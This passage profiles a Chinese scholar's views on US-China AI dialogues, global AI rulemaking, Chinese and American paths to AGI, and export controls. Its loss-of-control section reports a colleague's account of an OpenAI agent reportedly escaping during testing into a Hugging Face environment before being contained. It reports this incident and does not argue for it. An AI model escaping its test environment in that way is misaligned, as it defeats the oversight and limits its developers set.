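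Lu contributed to CISS's June 2026 collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The development, application and governance of AI in China and the United States"), as a member of its AI project group. CISS says the group drew on its experience of the earlier dialogues. CISS's 2026 podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* includes him among guests with extensive Track II experience. He belongs to the group behind the dialogue, but neither source links him to a particular meeting, including any of its 14 rounds.

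The podcast and the collection also provide little evidence of his views on military AI. The podcast covered the risks of putting AI into early-warning and command systems, but CISS's published notes do not show who said what. In the collection, Lu wrote about routes to artificial general intelligence, while Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the chapter on military AI.

Qi proposes a crisis channel that officials would use only to establish whether a dangerous AI-related fault was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had disguised it, leaving the question of blame for later. This could help with the 2021 scenario in which a government mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Lu belongs to the same group as Qi, but the proposal is Qi's.

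### Did the governments listen?

US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table" rather than an attempt to get immediate results. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. The governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk for about two years.

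Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a new dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of keeping AI models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by 24 September the two sides had held a first AI discussion within their trade talks. During Xi's state visit that week, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and planned another round for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

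There is little evidence that Track II work influenced any of this. Qi writes that unofficial dialogues have had a real effect on policy, but he names no decision that they changed. The incident channel is the most plausible example of such influence. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who advised the Chinese team on both Carnegie projects, asked for incident reporting and crisis communication. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, called for an incident channel in *Foreign Policy* on 31 August, less than a month before the two governments agreed to one.

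The timing fits, but the idea is not new, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. Officials could also have influenced the scholars. CISS does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries, so its scholars may sometimes be publicising ideas that officials already favour. Even Xiao, who has good reason to value expert talks, thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political rather than technical.

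The November 2024 agreement is also a poor match for what Lu and his co-authors proposed in 2021. It keeps a human in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not prohibit either country from hacking the systems that inform that human. It also does not ban AI from those systems, and Sun Chenghao, another member of the CISS group, considers a complete ban unrealistic.

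## What does he say about governing AI and about technology competition?

In October 2023, SIIS published *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on who should write the international rules for AI and what those rules should cover. Lu is the first of its seven authors, most of whom were then at the institute. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) thought the United Nations was beginning to take the lead. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, had backed an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Security Council had just held its first meeting on AI. Lu and his colleagues thought the United States and its allies were meanwhile trying to "monopolize dominance" over the rules through smaller groups, such as AUKUS (a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. They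 also thought developing countries had little say, partly because these countries were behind in AI and partly because they showed little interest in making rules.

The evidence for a Western monopoly is mixed. Lu and colleagues criticised a February 2023 summit in The Hague on military AI for leaving out Russia, but later in the same report they cited it as an example of international cooperation because more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed a joint statement. They also dismissed Britain's upcoming AI safety summit as an attempt to control the discussion from London. Two years later, Lu and Cai listed China's attendance at the British summit among its efforts to cooperate on rules.

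### Rules for AI and China's part in writing them

Lu and colleagues wanted rules in five fields: ethics, international security, technical safety, innovation and social development. The last two are mostly about spreading AI rather than restraining it. On technical safety, they wanted people to supervise AI systems throughout development and use, understand how the systems reach decisions, and test them for dangerous capabilities. They also called it a major challenge to keep AI in line with human goals and ethics (value alignment). They quoted the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

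AI researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean ways of supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Lu and colleagues use almost the same term in a simpler sense, for effective supervision in general and for preventing people from using AI dangerously. That is a reasonable goal for a regulator, but it leaves out the hardest technical problem, which is supervising AI whose work people can't check.

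The report attributes three values to China: safe and orderly development, "responsible" AI, and open exchange among many participants. Development comes first, since Lu and colleagues write that governance exists to serve it and that domestic rules should not sacrifice technological progress. Many other governments share this priority, but it is hard to see when a country that holds it would choose to slow AI development.

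They recommend that China work mainly through the UN, speak up for developing countries, share technology with them, and hold separate dialogues on AI safety and stability with the United States, Britain and others. They also want Chinese companies to become "the main force in international rulemaking", which is somewhat at odds with working mainly through the UN, where only states vote.

In the report's English version, China should strive "to gain the initiative" in making rules. The Chinese original uses *zhudaoquan* (主导权), meaning leading or dominant power, which is also its word for what the West is trying to monopolise. Lu and colleagues are therefore telling Chinese readers that China should seek the position they criticise Western countries for wanting. They would presumably answer that China would use it on behalf of the developing world. But they want China to combine developing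 countries' positions with its own, and they don't explain what happens when the two conflict.

### Telling his views from Beijing's

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in the same month. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups of states and supports discussing an international AI body under the UN. Lu commented on the initiative in January 2024 in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance"), a set of five essays by Chinese scholars.

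Lu first argues that the Initiative differs from Western approaches and improves on them. He traces its "people-centred" principle to ancient Chinese thought, and he names the American-led groups that the Chinese government had criticised only in general terms. He then argues that China wants to find common ground, and that the Initiative is a non-binding framework which other countries can adapt. The second argument is more convincing, because UNESCO's 193 member states had already adopted ethical principles for AI in 2021, and many of the Initiative's demands, such as fairness and accountability, are similar. Lu also calls the Initiative a guide to action, but it sets no deadlines and gives nobody a specific task.

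Parts of the commentary, including the list of American-led groups, repeat the joint report almost word for word. Lu signed the commentary alone, so it is fair to treat those passages as his own view. The joint report attributed developing countries' weak voice to their late start and lack of motivation. Lu's one change is to add that rich countries' monopoly makes the problem worse.

He follows the official line less closely in *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理* ("Artificial intelligence: the application and governance of a strategic technology"), an essay from his last years at SIIS. In it, he wants governments, companies and technical experts to negotiate as equals and respect each other's technical abilities and commercial interests. This is closer to the multistakeholder model than to the UN-centred approach in the joint report.

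Lu's own views are harder to identify in the *Research Report on Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which the World Internet Conference released at Wuzhen in November 2024. Tongji University says that its experts were "deeply involved" in writing it and that Lu attended the closed-door forum where it was released. The university does not name the experts, so the report is not evidence of what Lu thinks.

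### Two paths to AGI

In the June 2026 CISS collection, Lu compares Chinese and American approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn, reason and adapt across many fields. He first notes that some researchers think AGI requires a better understanding of intelligence itself, while many companies expect to reach it by training larger versions of existing models with more data and computing power. Lu thinks both sides wrongly assume that technology and commerce will drive progress and that governments will only help or regulate.

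Lu argues for a larger government role because nobody knows which technical route will lead to AGI, how long it will take or what AGI will do to society. He thinks markets left alone may settle on one route too early and put resources in the wrong places. He wants governments to make long-term exploration affordable, politically acceptable and reasonably safe, without choosing the technology themselves.

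Lu also describes AGI as having the character of a public good, which is harder to defend. Economists use that term for things like street lighting, which people can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to charge for. A company could charge for an AGI system or refuse access to it. Investors have also been willing to pay for the research, and Lu and Cai describe huge spending on American AI despite uncertain returns. The danger that everyone will back the same method therefore seems more serious than the danger that nobody will invest.

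Lu calls the American approach "model-centred". The government makes plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies try to build ever more capable models. Washington hopes that their lead will let it set global standards. This approach can produce breakthroughs quickly, but it concentrates data and computing power, and it leaves little room to change course if the favoured method stops working.

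Lu writes that China treats AI as general infrastructure. The state builds computing networks, coordinates ministries and opens up industries and public services to AI, so that the country's capabilities grow as the technology spreads. He expects this approach to be more stable and easier to control, but coordination takes a lot of resources and breakthroughs may take longer.

Lu declines to say which path is better, calling both rational responses to national circumstances. But he describes a more serious risk for the American path, which can fail if companies bet on the wrong technology, than for the Chinese path, which he says is at worst slow and costly. Governments can bet on the wrong technology too, and Lu gives no example of an unfashionable line of research that China has kept alive. His *Wen Hui Bao* commentary a month later openly favoured the Chinese path.

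### Does the contrast hold?

Lu dates systematic American planning for AGI to 2016, when the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That report discussed general AI but predicted that it was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent systems should have little effect on policy at the time. Most of its recommendations concern AI built for particular tasks, so it is poor evidence of an early plan for AGI.

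His later examples are mixed. He treats Stargate, a huge data-centre project, as the means of carrying out a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. But Joe Biden signed the order, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a private venture a week later, when Donald Trump was already president. Lu also cites the Genesis Mission of November 2025, a US government programme that aims to use advanced models in energy, materials and life-science research. Applying AI across whole fields of science in this way looks rather like the path he attributes to China.

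Lu writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly mention AGI. But in his earlier essay on strategic technology, he quoted an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, which called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), and he cited the statement as political support for developing the technology vigorously. Lu uses this term for AGI, though it can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a record of a meeting is arguably not a strategy document.

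Chinese laboratories are more open about pursuing AGI. According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently discussed AGI in public, stressing long-term development and safety evaluation. She also reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the best American models. China has companies trying to build more advanced models as well as a government trying to spread AI applications.

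Lu counts the ambitions of American companies as part of the American path, but his account of the Chinese path comes mainly from government plans. He could fairly reply that he is comparing national policies, and he does say that China is not betting *entirely* on frontier models. Still, if he treated companies the same way in both countries, the contrast would be smaller, because leading companies in both pursue AGI. It would probably still be real, because Beijing does more than Washington to organise the spread of AI.

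### Losing control of AI

The AGI essay does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI, but two of Lu's colleagues raise it in the same volume. Xiao lists it among the subjects of recent Track II talks, and Sun Chenghao says China and the United States share the problem of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping control.

In his earlier essay, Lu accepted that humans might lose control of AI if it surpassed them in cognitive ability and could make its own decisions. But he attributed the idea's popularity partly to science fiction and partly to the difficulty of understanding such a complex technology, which he said had together produced a "technology panic". He argued that governments should try to understand AI faster and become better at governing it, rather than halt its development.

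The origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. Many signatories of the extinction statement that Lu and colleagues quoted in 2023 build AI systems, so confusion about the technology is unlikely to explain their concern. There is also more evidence now. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Lu's essay gave readers little reason to expect this kind of failure, though the incident was far from a threat to humanity.

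Some of his recommendations would help with such cases. He wants more research into how AI systems reach decisions, along with technical standards and monitoring of system behavior. He does not say what a government should do if monitoring reveals a system that its developers cannot control. Since he has ruled out halting development in general, it would be useful to know whether he would accept a pause for one system.

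### The case against decoupling

Lu sees American technology restrictions as a major obstacle to cooperation, a view he held before he wrote regularly about AI. In a July 2021 commentary summarised by China-US Focus, he observed that almost all technology eventually touches on cybersecurity. A government can therefore nearly always find a security reason to restrict a technology.

In *Huawei Game Ends. Now What?*, Lu (2021) complained that the "national security exception" had become the norm, with 1 percent of perceived risk outweighing 99 percent assurance. Technology companies depend on worldwide supply chains and research, so restrictions force them to prepare for a split between China and the United States, which raises their costs without settling the governments' concerns. He thought a government that targeted a single company would damage its own credibility, even if it cited national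 security.

In the same article, Lu considers a more limited policy proposed by Samm Sacks, an American specialist on cyber policy. Her "small yard, high fence" would place strict controls on technologies that matter to the military, in which the United States leads and China lacks know-how, and fewer controls elsewhere. Lu replied that everything depends on the size of the yard and the height of the fence. He ended by urging governments to reject embargoes and blockades altogether, although his reply to Sacks sounds open to discussing where the limits should be.

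By 2025, Lu and Cai thought the small yard had become a large one with deep walls. They counted 3,163 entities on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, though that total is worldwide. They also wrote that Washington had brought AI research papers and academic exchanges under control, but cited no source. They called American policy a "full blockade", which is too strong because they also record that Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China in July 2025. Boris Babic notes in a January 2026 essay for Fortune China that Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

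Lu and Cai argue that decoupling makes AI harder to govern in several ways. Researchers increasingly write papers with colleagues in their own political bloc, so the blocs do less joint work on ethics and risk. Companies have to build separate products and supply chains, and developing countries feel pressure to choose between them. Diplomats use UN meetings to confront each other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that the aggressive American approach is disrupting progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

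Restrictions plausibly make cooperation harder, but some of Lu and Cai's evidence is thin. They write that nearly 40 percent of American AI research in 2023 involved international collaboration and that the share had fallen markedly in the past two years. The source they cite dates from 2024, so it can't cover much of that fall. Restrictions have also not stopped the two governments from talking, since they agreed to a new AI dialogue in May 2026 with many controls still in force. Xiao argues more narrowly and usefully that the governments should avoid new sanctions immediately before a round of talks.

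### The security case, and China's own controls

American supporters of restrictions start from the same facts about interdependence but draw the opposite conclusion. In his foreword to Bateman's 2022 study of decoupling, Eric Schmidt, who chaired a US commission on AI and national security, warned that the country was "deeply technologically enmeshed with its chief long-term rival". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued for export controls to slow China down. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks they have already slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capacity. Babic reports both views, though he thinks governments should stop treating AI as a race.

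Some critics of Trump want tighter controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts in Washington at the renewed sales of H20 chips. Other measures aim to keep Chinese technology out of the United States. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US China Decoupling in AI* (2025) covers a bill to separate American AI capabilities from China's, and a decision by Georgia's public universities to ban DeepSeek over data security and cybersecurity risks. Lu's complaint about tiny perceived risks applies better to bans like this one than to chip controls, because inspectors can check a product for flaws but can't determine what a military will later do with advanced chips.

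Lu's account of AI supports the American case for restricting chip exports to China more than he acknowledges. In his essay on strategic technology, he writes that AI has both civilian and military uses, that progress in one helps the other, and that an early lead tends to grow. He also thinks major powers must stay at the forefront of technology. An American official who accepted all this would have a strong reason to deny China the best chips, even at some cost to American companies.

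The best reply is that the controls don't work well enough to justify their drawbacks. Lu and Cai point to DeepSeek's R1 model, which they say came close to leading Western models with one-twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. They add that open-source models can spread around the world without anyone shipping chips. But it is hard to know how much faster China would have advanced without the controls. Some in Washington also suspect Chinese companies of *distillation*, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, and could see China's progress as a reason to close more gaps in the controls.

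China has its own export controls. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. In August 2020, they added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including voice recognition and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say in whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

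A licence requirement is milder than an embargo, and national security is a legitimate reason for export controls, whether Beijing or Washington gives it. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed using "unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers to development. Whether China's own licensing is consistent with this position depends on which exports Beijing refuses. Lu's October 2021 article against embargoes appeared more than a year after the change to the catalogue but does not mention it, and it gives no way to tell a justified Chinese restriction from an unjustified American one.
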